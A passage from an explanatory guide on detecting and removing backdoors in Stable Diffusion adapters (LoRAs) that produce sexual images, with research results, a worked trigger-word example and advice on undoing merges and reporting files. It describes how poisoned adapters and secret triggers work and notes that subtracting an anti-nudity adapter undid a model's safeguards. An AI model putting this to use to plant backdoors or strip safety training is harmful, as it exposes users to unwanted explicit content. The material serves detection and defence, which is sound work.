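| 0.8 | 4% | 82% | 72% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 64% | 92% | 80% | 96% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 94% | 90% | 100% |

According to the paper, success rates in three of the four scenarios (web address, logo and sexual images) rise from near zero at an adapter scale of 0.5 to over 90% at 1.0. That matches the web address results and roughly matches those for sexual images, but the logo already appeared in 54% of images at 0.5. Across all five adapters altered to produce sexual images, the rates were 2% to 24% at 0.5 and 80% to 98% at 1.0.

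A steep curve suggests that the adapter is the cause, because nothing else changed between the tests. It doesn't prove intent, since an adapter with no backdoor that was trained partly on nudes could produce the same curve. So could an adapter that undoes the checkpoint's safety training, as the Pokémon adapter did.

It helps to measure the curve again without the suspect word. If the rate rises just as much, the adapter has a general bias towards nudity. If it rises only with the word, the adapter has linked that word to nudity, but honest captions could have created the link. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for a meaningless string that reliably produces nudity.

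Scales above 1.0 are less useful for telling these causes apart, because at those scales the sexual-image backdoors activated without their secret string in up to 12% of images. That could look like an ordinary biased adapter.

### A worked example

Suppose Tomas is illustrating a walking club's newsletter and enters the prompt "a woman walking beside a canal on a misty morning, watercolour". He uses Meadow, an SDXL checkpoint, with three adapters, each at a scale of 0.8: Wash for watercolour, Grain for paper texture and Rainwear for coats. One image shows a naked woman who is clearly an adult. The files and counts are invented.

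Tomas runs the saved settings again and gets the same image. He then makes 100 images with each combination of adapters, using new seeds. Removing one of the three adapters leaves a pair, so the eight possible combinations cover both steps 3 and 4. At two seconds per image, the 800 images take about 27 minutes.

| Adapters loaded on Meadow | Explicit images out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Wash | 28 |
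| Grain | 2 |
| Rainwear | 4 |
| Wash and Grain | 33 |
| Wash and Rainwear | 29 |
| Grain and Rainwear | 4 |
| All three | 31 |

To check whether removing Wash really matters, Tomas compares 31 explicit images out of 100 with 4 out of 100. If the two rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each from $n$ images, and $p$ is their average, a simple test is

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}} = \frac{0.31 - 0.04}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.175 \times 0.825/100}} \approx 5.0$$

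If the true rates were equal, $z$ would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about one time in 20. Tomas plans about ten comparisons, which would give him roughly a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. He therefore requires a $z$ of at least 2.8, which 5.0 easily exceeds. Removing Grain lowers the count only from 31 to 29, which gives a $z$ of 0.3, so he has no reason to suspect it.

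Meadow alone produced three explicit images, and plain SDXL produced none in another 100. The formula is unreliable for counts this small. Fisher's exact test, which statistical software includes, gives a probability of about 25% that a difference at least this large would occur by chance, so Tomas can't conclude that Meadow is worse than SDXL.

With only Wash loaded, dropping "misty" reduces the number of explicit images from 28 to 3, while dropping any other single word leaves it between 24 and 31. He then tries "a woman reading in a misty garden" and gets 24 explicit images with Wash and 2 without it. When he drops "misty" from the new prompt and keeps Wash, he gets 3. The original prompt produces 21 on plain SDXL with Wash, so the problem doesn't depend on Meadow.

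At scales of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the counts are 4, 11, 28 and 57 for the original prompt, and 2, 3, 3 and 5 without "misty". Wash has clearly linked "misty" with nudity.

The adapter's metadata lists 40 training pictures, with the tags "misty" and "nude" appearing nine times each. Its maker may have included nine paintings of bathers at dawn. But a dishonest publisher could have written the same metadata, so Tomas can report an undisclosed behaviour but can't say whether anyone planted it.

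### Removing the file or undoing a merge

If the cause is an adapter that the user loads separately, unloading it stops the problem. Restarting the program before repeating the test clears any changed weights left in memory. Unloading doesn't help if someone has merged the adapter into the checkpoint.

If a merge can't be rebuilt without the bad file, someone with the original adapter can subtract $\hat{s}\,BA$ from each of the merge's matrices, where $BA$ is the adapter's change to that matrix and $\hat{s}$ is the adapter's recorded share. If the true share is $s$, then $(s-\hat{s})BA$ remains. Suppose someone baked in the adapter at 0.8 and later averaged the checkpoint 50:50 with a clean one. The true share is now 0.4, so subtracting 0.8 would leave the adapter at −0.4.

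Subtracting an adapter can itself change what a model generates. Kim and colleagues subtracted an anti-nudity adapter from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had never contained it, and the model generated explicit images from a mildly suggestive prompt. Subtracting their Pokémon adapter reduced nudity somewhat, even when they prompted for it.

If the share is unknown but the base model's matrix $W_0$ is available, this calculation can estimate it:

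$$\hat{s} = \frac{\langle M - W_0,\; BA\rangle}{\lVert BA\rVert^2}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding the results. If the merge's other changes are unrelated to the adapter, they mostly cancel out. For a 768-by-768 matrix, random changes ten times as large as the adapter's would typically shift the estimate by about 0.013. Real files often share styles and training pictures, so the error can be much larger. If the estimates vary between parts of the denoiser, the merge may have used different ratios for them.

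Subtracting the adapter also removes the style the user wanted from it, and can fail if someone trained the merged model further. Kim and colleagues found that their second adapter had apparently learned to counteract the first, so later training can depend on an earlier adapter in ways that subtraction won't undo. More training isn't a proven fix either, because Chen and colleagues have yet to test pruning or full retraining on PoisonLoRA.

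### Finding descendants

Exact copies of a file are easiest to find. Civitai's public interface lets anyone look up a file by its hash, and a hub's staff can also search private uploads. A hash search misses edited copies because their hashes differ.

A moderator can trace merges made from a bad file by finding the models that list it as a parent, then the models that list those as parents. Hugging Face displays many of these relationships on its model pages. This search misses undeclared merges and private copies on people's computers.

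The estimate $\hat{s}$ can help identify undeclared descendants. If most matrices in a suspected merge give a share near 0.3, the merge probably contains the adapter. The moderator should run the same calculation with several unrelated adapters of the same style to learn which values occur by coincidence. A descendant that contains the bad file may still behave normally, so the hub needs to test it before telling users that it produces explicit images.

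The Civitai records that Wagner and Cetinic collected include the settings and files used to make many images. A moderator can also search these records for explicit images made with the suspect file from ordinary prompts, though people often don't publish their failed images.

### Reporting the file

Tomas's report to the hub should give the exact version and full hash of Wash, his settings, and the counts with and without both the adapter and "misty". He should keep a copy of the file, because the publisher could replace it, and offer to supply an image instead of attaching one. If he had found a secret string, he would need to send it privately, because posting it in a review would let anyone use it.

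The hub may decline to act if the adapter's page already mentions nudity. If the page doesn't, the moderator can repeat the comparison and ask the publisher to disclose the behaviour or correct the file. An honest publisher might retrain Wash without the nine pictures, but people who have the old version will keep it unless the hub can notify them.
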